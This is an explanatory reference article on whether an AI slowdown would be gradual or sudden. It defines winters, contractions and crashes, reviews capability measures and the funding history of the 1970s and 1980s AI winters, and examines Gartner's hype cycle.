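# Would a slowdown in AI be a soft winter or a sudden crash?

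## What would count as a soft winter, and what as a crash?

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence, and interest in it, fall well below their earlier levels. The field has had two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. According to *AI winter*, a TechTarget glossary entry for business readers, the word "winter" implies a quiet period that will pass.

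People have argued for years about whether a third AI winter is coming, and whether it would be a gradual slowdown or an abrupt collapse. Much of the disagreement is over what "slowdown" means. Some people mean that each new model will be a smaller improvement on the last, others mean that cloud companies will order fewer chips, and many are thinking only of the shares they own. Six quantities can slow, and not necessarily at the same time.

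| Quantity | How people measure it | Can its level halve? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores, METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index | Hardly: the best result so far stays the best result so far |
| Installed compute (all AI computing capacity in operation) | Estimates from chip sales and data-centre records | Only if owners retire chips much faster than they add them |
| Capital expenditure, or capex (spending on chips, data centres and power supply) | Quarterly accounts, above all those of the hyperscalers: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and usually Meta | Yes |
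| Revenue and use | Company accounts, run rates, surveys, counts of users | Yes |
| Share prices | The drawdown, meaning the percentage fall from a peak to a later low | Yes, within weeks |
| Attention | Counts of news stories and web searches | Yes |

The right-hand column rules out some answers in advance. Analysts usually chart capability as the best score any model has reached to date, which can stop rising but cannot fall. That kind of chart can't show a crash, whatever happens to the companies.

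Revenue can also mislead, because annual revenue and the run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year, can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company earns 10 a month throughout one year, 20 a month from January to September of the next, and 8 a month from October. Its annual revenue has risen by 70%, but its run rate has fallen by 60% since September. A reporter in December could accurately use either figure.

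### Level, growth and acceleration

If yearly spending on AI went from 100 to 200 to 400, its level, the amount spent in a given year, would be 400 in the third year. Its growth, the percentage change from one year to the next, would be 100% both times. Its acceleration, the change in growth, would be zero, even though spending kept rising.

| Case | Spending after 400 | Growth | A likely headline |
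|---|---|---|---|
| Soft winter | 520, 598, 658 | 30%, 15%, 10% | "AI boom cools" |
| Contraction | 320 | −20% | "AI winter arrives" |
| Crash | 180 | −55% | "AI bubble bursts" |

In the soft winter, spending reaches a new high every year and totals 1,776 over the three cold years, against 700 in the three boom years. But a chip maker that had built factories for another doubling, to 800, would sell 35% less than it had planned in a year when its sales rose by 30%. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so a soft winter in spending could bring a crash in shares.

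Some writers have also used gentler terms. Fortune's *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (2025) offered its readers help with a "cold snap", and the blogger Fenollosa's *The end of the winters* (2025) proposed "AI autumn" for what he took to be the worst case. In that case, capital dries up and researchers carry on by making smaller, more efficient models. That would be a crash in spending but a soft winter or less in capability. Fenollosa chose a mild name because he was looking at the models, and an investor in data centres would have chosen a harsher one.

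The same split appears in the hardware figures, where a crash in purchases can produce a soft winter in installed compute. If the invented series is the computing capacity bought each year, and no chips are retired, installed compute runs 100, 300, 700. If purchases then crash to 180 in the fourth year, installed compute still rises to 880, but its growth drops from 133% to 26%.

Acceleration is the hardest of the measures to keep in mind, as an example from late 2026 shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If growth returned to its old rate, the pace would roughly halve.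 Scores would still climb at a speed that seemed brisk in 2025, but some people would surely say AI had hit a wall. The estimate deserves some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Where the lines fall

From here on the words have fixed meanings.

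- A soft winter is a slowdown lasting a year or more in which growth drops but the yearly level does not fall.
- A contraction is a fall in the yearly level of less than half.
- A crash is a fall in the yearly level of half or more within two years.

Share prices have no yearly total, so for them the level is the price and the fall runs from peak to low.

The two-year window is this reference's own convention, chosen because a collapse that starts in July is spread over two sets of annual accounts. If annual spending goes from 400 to 280 to 190, it never halves in a single year, but it falls 52.5% over two, which counts as a crash. Some painful declines still don't count as crashes. Spending that shrinks by 20% a year for four years ends 59% down but never falls more than 36% in any two years, so it counts as a long contraction.

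The soft-winter definition is loose in a way that matters more, because it sets no minimum for how far growth must drop. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Taken literally, the definition puts new computing capacity in a soft winter from 2024 onwards, although 2024 is not generally remembered as an AI winter. A prediction of a soft winter is therefore weak unless the speaker specifies which quantity's growth will drop and by how much.

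A soft winter is not an AI winter in the strict sense, because funding never falls below its earlier level. A crash isn't necessarily one either, because a winter lasts years. If spending went from 400 to 180 and then to 420, that would be a crash followed by a recovery.

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, set a stricter test in 2023. He counted only a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment as an AI winter, and he thought one unlikely by 2030. A loss of excitement was not enough, because in his view a proper winter always includes a loss of funding. His threshold of half matches the definition of a crash above, but he looks only at investment and sets no limit on how long the fall may take. In the invented series, only the drop to 180 passes his test, which does not distinguish the drop to 320 from uninterrupted growth. The public had clearly lost interest in self-driving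 cars, but his impression, from data he admitted were thin, was that investment had hardly declined. By his rule they never had a winter, though they would have had one if winters were judged by public attention.

Wall Street's thresholds are much lower. A correction is a fall of 10% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Both are fairly common. WFTV's *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*, an Associated Press explainer, cites counts by the research firm CFRA for the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Since 1946, the index has had 25 corrections that stopped short of a bear market, with an average loss of nearly 14.1%, and 14 bear markets, with an average loss of 32%. That is about one bear market every six years, and the average one would count as a contraction in this report.

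Setting the threshold for a crash at a fall of half seems right for share prices, since a lower one would be met about every six years and the word would mean little. For capex, half is arguably too high. Companies sign contracts and borrow on the expectation of growth, so a fall from 400 to 210 would hurt almost as much as one from 400 to 190, though only the second would count as a crash. Any threshold will separate similar cases, so those near it should be described by the size of the fall as well as the label.

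### How fast capability is moving

The money quantities come from accounts and exchanges. Capability needs a ruler that somebody has to build, and two of them dominate the debate.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to work through tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

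$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance drops as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less. It is an average over very uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

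METR's test suite has too few long tasks to measure long time horizons reliably. In January, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and that it had timed humans on just five of those. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but performance on work that calls for judgment lags. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

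Such a chart is more reliable for the growth rate of time horizons than for their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, writes that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but do get harder beyond that. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Once models passed the half-hour mark, the doubling time could lengthen simply because human time is an uneven measure of difficulty, even if AI progress had not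 slowed.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam objects to relying on METR's tasks because real work is messier. He cites internal figures from the AI companies, which support him on how long a task agents can now handle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided in October 2026. That puts the task length at which they succeed half the time at a few hours at most, far below 16. But the estimate had doubled from 23% in March. Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That may well be true, and it counts against the forecasts, but it would show a slowdown only if growth was also slower than last year.

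The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is meant to keep tracking progress after models reach top scores on individual benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, Epoch can work out which is harder, and a chain of such comparisons puts old and new models on one scale. A model scores higher by doing better on harder benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so differences between scores are meaningful in points but mean little as percentages.

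On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record Epoch score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues place it above the trend for reasoning models, which was already steeper than the one before late 2024, but they note that it is a single data point. Ten days later, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched it, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195*. Epoch re-estimates its scores as evidence comes in, so records should be compared within one edition. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the November newsletter gives it as 169. That three-point revision is more than half the new record's five-point lead.

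So in November 2026 neither measure showed capability slowing, but AI shares fell sharply over the same weeks. According to Wall Street Journal figures in Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains*, the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its October peak, Nvidia was 48% below its own peak, and the memory-chip maker Micron was 53% below its peak. If a crash means a fall of at least 50%, Micron had crashed and Nvidia had not.

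## Did the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s come suddenly?

In the usual account, money for AI stopped abruptly twice, after a hostile report in the 1970s and after a market collapse in the late 1980s. Wikipedia dates the two winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, December 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh complains that the story of the earlier one owes more to online summaries than to scholarly history. An essay in Technology's Stories (2018) follows a Japanese convention and instead counts two booms between 1956 and 1996, each followed by a bust. Neither way of counting shows how fast funding fell. That is easier to see by taking the decisions in date order and asking what each one cut, by how much and for how long.

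### The cuts of 1966 to 1976

AI funding was easy to cut in the 1960s because it came from so few sources. The US defence department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review and did not ask for specific results. Haigh adds that the field was also vulnerable because its researchers needed large, expensive computers and for decades had almost nothing to sell.

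Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the US defence department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on progress in machine translation, and American funding then dried up. Haigh gives no dollar figures, but this sounds like a crash. It hit one branch of AI, eight years before the usual starting date of the first winter.

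The US government next tightened its control over AI funding. The US National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, dates this to 1969. Lawrence Roberts took over DARPA's computing office that year and gave AI its own line in the budget, which exposed it to regular scrutiny. In November Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the defence department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. Haigh dates a law with the same aim, directed at ARPA itself, to 1973, so Congress may well have acted twice. Under the new rules, DARPA's AI funding for the biggest laboratories, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, "did not cease or even diminish much", according to the National Research Council, but DARPA now wanted interim reports and tangible results.

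In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill delivered a survey of AI to Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh writes that the council wanted it as a justification for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh, then the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but he opposed the ambition to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence, judging that ambition by its practical success. When John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, objected in a debate that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, Lighthill answered that it was time to give up on turbulence.

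Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, repeats the usual view that after Lighthill's report the British government ended its support for AI research at nearly all universities. If so, British AI grants crashed, though Menzies gives no yearly totals. Haigh thinks it unclear how, or even whether, the report's attack on one controversial laboratory set off a collapse in other countries. The American defence department responded with its own review panel, and DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a defined military purpose. SRI, the California institute that had built the mobile robot Shakey, suffered as a result. The report's influence on these American changes is disputed, since the computer scientist Amarel said that "it didn't affect this country".

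The best-documented cut came around 1976. Five years earlier, Roberts had committed $3 million a year to a programme on understanding continuous speech, and he planned to fund it for another five years. The annual commitment was nearly four times what MIT's Project MAC, one of DARPA's main investments, spent on AI, which was about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget. A Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came close to the programme's goals, which included a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and may have exceeded them. But nobody had agreed in advance how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers considered the programme a failure. DARPA cancelled the planned second five years and did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

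So this budget line lost nearly all its money, though the rest of the AI budget apparently did not. In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a conference panel, Ron Ohlander of DARPA says he heard from colleagues that the agency gave up speech research in favour of newer interests but kept most of its AI programme. IBM went on working on speech, as did James and Janet Baker, who had started at Carnegie Mellon under the DARPA programme. By 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, was selling a program with a 23,000-word vocabulary.

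### Did the field shrink in the 1970s?

Haigh found that the field grew during the supposed winter of the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the ACM, the American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill reported in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew about 19% a year before the report and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

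Haigh also checked how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of English-language books. Its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which histories of the field usually describe as a golden age, but rose steadily through the 1970s.

He attributes the discrepancy to DARPA's demands falling hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many ordinary universities that had never had a large contract to lose.

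The best reply to Haigh is that he counted people, whereas a winter is mainly a loss of money. Joining a society costs little, so membership can grow even when funding doesn't. Enrolments at the main AI centres had grown rapidly during DARPA's first decade, so part of SIGART's growth in the 1970s may be a delayed effect of the generous funding of the 1960s. If a field's membership nearly triples while its grants stay the same, each researcher has about a third as much money, which is a serious loss even though total funding hasn't fallen. Haigh accepts that people at the most visible sites may have been suffering.

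Yearly totals showing that AI grants fell between 1974 and 1980 would settle the matter, but nobody has produced them. The National Research Council, which studied the American side closely, found that the three leading universities kept most of their money and that the turn towards practical work eventually brought in more. The evidence supports a series of sharp local losses, spread over ten years, in a growing field. Interest rose in the 1970s and a fall in total funding is unproven, so the decade does not clearly meet either condition for an AI winter. Britain may have had a winter in those years, but the case for a worldwide one is weak.

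### The warning of 1984

Haigh calls the second winter the real one in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM two months after his first column, and describes the boom that came before it. Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply several hundred or more hand-written rules to imitate a specialist. One called XCON turned customers' orders for DEC's computers into lists of parts, and DEC claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. One founder recalled start-ups appearing at a rate of about one a week. Japan had announced an ambitious state programme in advanced computing, and fear of it made American funders more willing to spend. In 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing programme, which promised $1 billion over ten years for machine intelligence and three military applications, including a self-driving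 vehicle.

According to the transcript of a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale described an "AI Winter", a phrase he said others were already using. In his worst case, autonomous vehicles would fail within five years, Japan's government would get out of computing, every start-up would go under, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He did not think this, or even a milder version of it, was likely. Popular histories often credit Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank with predicting the bust at that conference, and one of them, *This week in The History of AI*, adds that the prediction came true three years later. Minsky was not on the panel.

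Schank, also at Yale, proposed a mechanism. Large companies such as Schlumberger, Xerox and Exxon were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people to staff them, so the groups would produce less than their employers expected. Chief executives would then complain to people as senior as the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions and got nothing, and both government and corporate funding would dry up. On this view, disappointment would spread quickly from companies to government because their leaders talk to one another.

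The panel was already arguing over whether a slowdown would be soft or sudden. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted that disappointment would lead to withdrawal. He expected buyers with inflated hopes to become better informed and carry on, as long as a fair share of systems proved useful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State thought there might be an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink and become less fragile without bursting. Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, foresaw a shakeout among the makers of AI machines and expert systems while the government kept paying.

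### What the government's money did

For the next four years, Ohlander was right about funding. The percentages below are calculated from figures the National Research Council reprints for federal spending on AI research, with and without the Strategic Computing programme.

| Year | Federal AI research, $ million | Change on the year | Without Strategic Computing, $ million | Change on the year |
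|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 105.6 | | 56.6 | |
| 1985 | 157.1 | +49% | 94.1 | +66% |
| 1986 | 252 | +60% | 136 | +45% |
| 1987 | 257 | +2% | 165 | +21% |
| 1988 | 274 | +7% | 159 | −4% |

Federal spending on AI reached a record in 1987, the year the second winter is usually said to begin, and another in 1988. But its growth rate fell from 60% to 2% in a single year, and with prices rising by about 4% a year, the 1987 figure was a small cut in real terms. This was a soft winter as defined earlier, though it would still have felt harsh to a contractor who had hired for another year of 60% growth. The Council warns that the division of budgets into categories is somewhat arbitrary, so the totals are more trustworthy than the category figures.

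DARPA cut its basic AI research by 18% in 1988, from $44 million to $36 million, while agencies outside the defence department raised theirs by 32%, and the total for basic research hardly moved. An archived Wikipedia article lists 1988 as the year when the Strategic Computing programme cancelled new spending on AI, yet the programme's share of the federal total (the difference between the two series above) rose from $92 million in 1987 to $115 million in 1988. Both can be true, because an agency that stops signing new contracts still has to pay for the old ones, and its spending falls a year or more after the decision.

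The series ends in 1988, and any crash in federal money would have come after that. DARPA's annual budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a contraction of 37%, or about 9% a year. That budget also covered microelectronics and other subjects, and in 1995 DARPA was spending roughly $60 million on a separate applied programme in intelligent systems and software. Much of the money seems to have moved to applications under a different label.

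The Strategic Computing programme ended without a dramatic cancellation. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme from 1983 to 1993, DARPA's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". Helped by budget cuts under President Reagan, they redirected computer research towards high-performance machines for large numerical problems.

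Research on self-driving continued after the project ended. DARPA had also funded a vehicle laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, and in 1995 a van from that university crossed the United States. Menzies reports that a vision system steered for 98% of the 2,849 miles while people worked the brake and accelerator. Perhaps the crossing would have happened sooner with steadier funding. But as with speech, the best result kept improving while the sponsor lost interest.

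### What happened to the companies

The Lisp machine makers fell fastest. Lisp was the favourite programming language of AI researchers, but ordinary computers ran it slowly. Two companies that came out of MIT's laboratory, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (Phillips's 1999 thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*), sold expensive workstations with processors designed for it. They could charge a premium while general-purpose machines were too slow. Then workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved rapidly, software companies wrote expert-system tools that ran on cheaper hardware, and customers had little reason to pay extra.

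The National Research Council says that the market for Lisp machines collapsed, but gives no sales figures. The collapse is usually dated to 1987 and was probably a crash by any definition. It is weaker evidence of lost faith in AI than the standard account suggests, because a customer who replaced a Lisp machine with a Sun workstation could go on doing AI. It resembles the failure of a specialised chip maker when general-purpose chips catch up. However, doubts about expert systems were growing in the same years, and these were also a problem for sellers of Lisp machines.

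Expert systems declined more slowly. Companies had bought them to replace scarce experts but found that they needed new experts to keep the rules up to date. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. The systems may still have saved DEC money. Even at a generous estimate of $200,000 each, the staff would have cost less than $12 million a year, against claimed savings of more than $40 million. Smaller companies had less to save and were competing for the same few specialists, whose wages the boom had driven up. McCarthy complained that the systems were brittle, meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless.

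Haigh describes the collapse of a short-lived industry, but the Council's figures suggest that some commercial activity lasted. A 1997 estimate put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million a year, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use. American patents related to AI rose from roughly 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although looser rules on patenting algorithms account for some of the increase. Large manufacturers held most of these patents and built the techniques into bigger products, where customers did not see them.

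*Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, describes how the phrase had once attracted investors but then became a liability, so companies found it wise to hide any AI in their products. Some had begun avoiding the term a decade earlier. In 1984, an audience member from a Fortune 50 company told Schank that the company's four-person group was already trying to drop the term "AI". Counts of AI companies or projects therefore exaggerate both the earlier rise and the fall in the 1990s.

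Conference attendance stayed high for a while after the boom. Clancey and Mazzetti, in *AAAI News*, report 5,588 paid attendees at the association's 1988 conference, along with 96 vendors and 1,731 exhibition staff. Menzies charts attendance from the early 1980s to 2002 and puts the peak in the mid-1980s. His scale stops at 6,000, so the 1988 meeting must have been close to the peak, a year into the supposed winter. Attendance fell far below that level at some point between 1988 and 1995, and it stayed low. The drop hurt the association's finances as well as its morale. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the trade shows and magazine advertising had brought in substantial income.

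Public discussion of AI took longest to fade. By the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in Google's book collection. Both fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010, references to AI were less than a third as frequent as at their peak and still declining, Haigh reports. A fall of two thirds over some twenty years is roughly 5% a year, far too slow to count as a crash. Meanwhile, AI became a standard part of the computer science curriculum. In South Korea, both AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

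### An old cut with a late effect

Commentators often credit Hendler's *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008) with linking the two winters. As they usually summarise it, the second winter had several causes, one of them a decade old. Cuts to basic research in the 1970s did little visible damage at the time because companies could still use ideas that laboratories had already produced. By the late 1980s, companies had used up those ideas. When customers found expert systems brittle, researchers had no better method ready to sell them. This happened just as the hardware market failed and DARPA changed direction.

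A gap in the research of the mid-1970s could well have led to a lack of new products in the late 1980s. For example, Stanford researchers began MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, in 1972 and finished it in 1980, and its reasoning engine, with the medical knowledge removed, became the model for the commercial tools of the following years. Schank also complained in 1984 that high salaries were drawing people away from hard scientific problems and into building applications, which fits this explanation.

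Hendler's argument that a research cut in the 1970s led to the commercial failure of the 1980s is weakest on the cut itself. If DARPA's funding for the leading laboratories hardly fell in the 1970s, less research was lost, unless the demand for quick results did the damage by itself. Federal funding for basic AI research then nearly doubled, from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988, though that money would have come too late to rescue the expert-system companies. Hand-written rules may also be inherently brittle, in which case no amount of earlier research would have fixed them. The idea of a delay still matters for whether a slowdown would be soft or sudden, because if Hendler is right, a mild squeeze on research can cause a sudden commercial failure ten years later, and people at the time will blame more recent events.

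### Who pays now

In 1988 DARPA supplied 68% of all federal money for AI research, so a change in one agency's priorities could reshape the field. Private companies now pay for most AI development. Steve Hall, chief AI officer at the advisory firm ISG, told Fortune in 2025 that much of the investment had gone to chips and hyperscalers, and he considered an AI winter a remote possibility. Customers also pay for AI directly, which hardly anyone did in 1973. A committee report could not end that income the way the ALPAC report ended grants for machine translation.

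Private money can fall faster than public money. In the 1980s, government spending flattened and then shrank over several years, while the Lisp machine makers, which depended on sales, failed quickly. Annual budgets and signed contracts slow cuts by public agencies, but a company can halve next year's orders in one planning meeting, and its shareholders can act even faster. Funding decisions are also once again made by a small number of people, now at a few cloud companies that watch one another closely rather than at a single DARPA office.

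A private bust would affect researchers too. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the boom in expert systems with the present one in language models, and observes that although commercial hopes drive the booms, the busts that follow reduce research funding as well as investment. Schank had also expected the trouble to spread from companies to the government. Today a bust would affect a laboratory inside a cloud company directly, because its research and commercial budgets come from the same place.

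## When enthusiasm for a technology cools, does it fade or collapse?

Some parts of the 1980s AI boom ended much faster than others. The Lisp machine makers failed within a few years, while mentions of AI in books took about two decades to fall by two thirds. AI has had only two winters, one of them disputed, which is too few to show which speed is normal, so it helps to look at how enthusiasm for other technologies has cooled. Many people in the industry expect a "hype cycle", in which a new technology becomes wildly popular, falls out of favour and recovers once people learn what it is good for.

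Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, drew the hype cycle as a curve in 1995. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve stands for visibility or expectations. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe its five stages:

1. Innovation trigger. A new idea attracts the press before anyone is sure how to use it.
2. Peak of inflated expectations. Early successes encourage unrealistic predictions, and companies start many projects, most of which fail.
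3. Trough of disillusionment. Word of the failures spreads, and interest and investment both fall.
4. Slope of enlightenment. People work out what the technology can and can't do, and practical uses multiply.
5. Plateau of productivity. The technology becomes mainstream and delivers steady benefits.

Gartner regularly places dozens of technologies on its hype cycle curve. According to Gartner, clients use the charts to decide whether to invest early or wait for better evidence. They treat the curve as a forecast that a technology in the trough should recover next, so a patient buyer has little to fear. That forecast is hard to test because writers don't agree on what the vertical axis measures. Some call it visibility without defining the word, while others count news stories.

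### Two curves added together

The usual explanation for the hype cycle curve's odd shape is that it is the sum of two simpler curves, which *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examines separately. The first is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which rise as excitement spreads from person to person and people overestimate what the technology can do, then drop when its limits become plain. The second is an S-shaped curve of technical maturity. Early money buys little improvement, then progress speeds up and finally levels off near the technology's limits.

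Pitkäranta and Hyvönen complain that researchers have only sketched how the two curves interact, although the interaction determines how fast and how deep the fall is. An invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose expectation peaks in year 3 at a height of 50, while maturity climbs towards 100 and passes its halfway mark in year $m$. Visibility in year $t$ is then

$$V(t) = 50\,e^{-(t-3)^2/4.5} + \frac{100}{1+e^{-(t-m)}}$$

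The wave of expectation is the same in every row of the table below. Only the timing of maturity changes.

| Maturity passes halfway in | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 62 | 67 | 71 | 80 | 90 | 99 |
| Year 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 69 | 83 | 99 |
| Year 10 | 50 | 40 | 21 | 9 | 6 | 50 |
| Never | 50 | 40 | 21 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

If maturity arrives early, visibility never falls. It doubles in year 2 but grows by only about 5% in year 5, which makes this a soft winter. If maturity arrives half a year later, visibility stalls for two years. If maturity takes until year 10, visibility falls by 58% in two years, which counts as a crash, and by 88% in four, before returning to its old peak.

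The two bottom rows are the same, to the nearest whole number, until year 5. Someone following only the press that year could not tell a technology that will recover from one that is finished. A steep fall in attention shows that a technology has not yet matured, but it doesn't help predict whether it will.

The sketch also shows a weakness in the model. Expectation and maturity have no common unit, so the heights of 50 and 100 are arbitrary, and a taller wave would have produced a deeper dip. By choosing the heights afterwards, someone could fit the model to almost any history, which makes it a poor forecasting tool.

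The two curves also affect each other. Excitement attracts money, and money can help a technology mature sooner. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker from the firm says that AI technologies are moving through the cycle quickly, partly because of the recent investment. Conversely, a loss of excitement that cuts research budgets would delay maturity and deepen the trough. Sociologists of technology call this the performative force of expectations, meaning that predictions change what people do. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) starts from that idea and from the charts that consultants sell, and compares internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. Such different cases are useful for building a theory, but three are too few to establish how often any pattern occurs.

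### How often technologies follow the curve

Steinert and Leifer tested Gartner's charts against evidence from outside the firm. They followed 46 energy technologies through its reports from 2003 to 2009 and examined three more closely: tidal power, solar panels and plants that turn coal into gas before burning it. They counted news articles and web searches for these three, then compared the counts with where Gartner had placed each technology and how it had chosen that position. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to adopt a mathematical model to measure each technology's position. Counting articles and searches is an improvement on an analyst's opinion, but it measures only attention. A fall in searches for tidal power would not show whether its funding had shrunk or its turbines had improved.

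Six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the research and looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports but did not dismiss hype as imaginary. They suggested that researchers look for a peak, a disappointment and a recovery within ordinary models of a technology's life cycle. Steinert worked on both studies and both used Gartner's records, so the second adds limited independent evidence.

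Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, went through Gartner's charts of emerging technologies for every year from 2000 to 2016 to see what had become of the technologies on them. He concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle, as quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. He thought people believe in the cycle because they remember the once-overhyped technologies they now use and forget the ones that disappeared.

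His Predictive Analytics World article opens with the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that nobody remarks on it any more. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition, which DARPA had stopped funding in the 1970s, looked almost ready in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extends Mullany's work using Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole sequence, from excitement through despondency to wide use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again.

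If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about 50 of every 100 entered the trough, since four in ten of those recovered and the recoveries make up 20 of every 100. About 30 of those that entered never recovered, and the remaining 50 of every 100 never went through a trough. Because "a fifth" is a rough estimate, the number entering the trough could easily be 40 or 60.

| Path | Of every 100 technologies, roughly | Examples in The Economist |
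|---|---|---|
| Trough, then recovery | 20 | Railways, the internet |
| Trough, no recovery so far | 30 | Web3, 3D printers in every home, carbon nanotubes |
| No trough | 50 | Cloud computing, solar power, social media |

The bottom row probably mixes successes with technologies that never attracted much notice or are still near their peak. Its examples are successes, and they show that a technology can go from obscurity to general use without a bust. Some companies still suffered. The Economist points out that Myspace declined while the number of people using social media kept rising.

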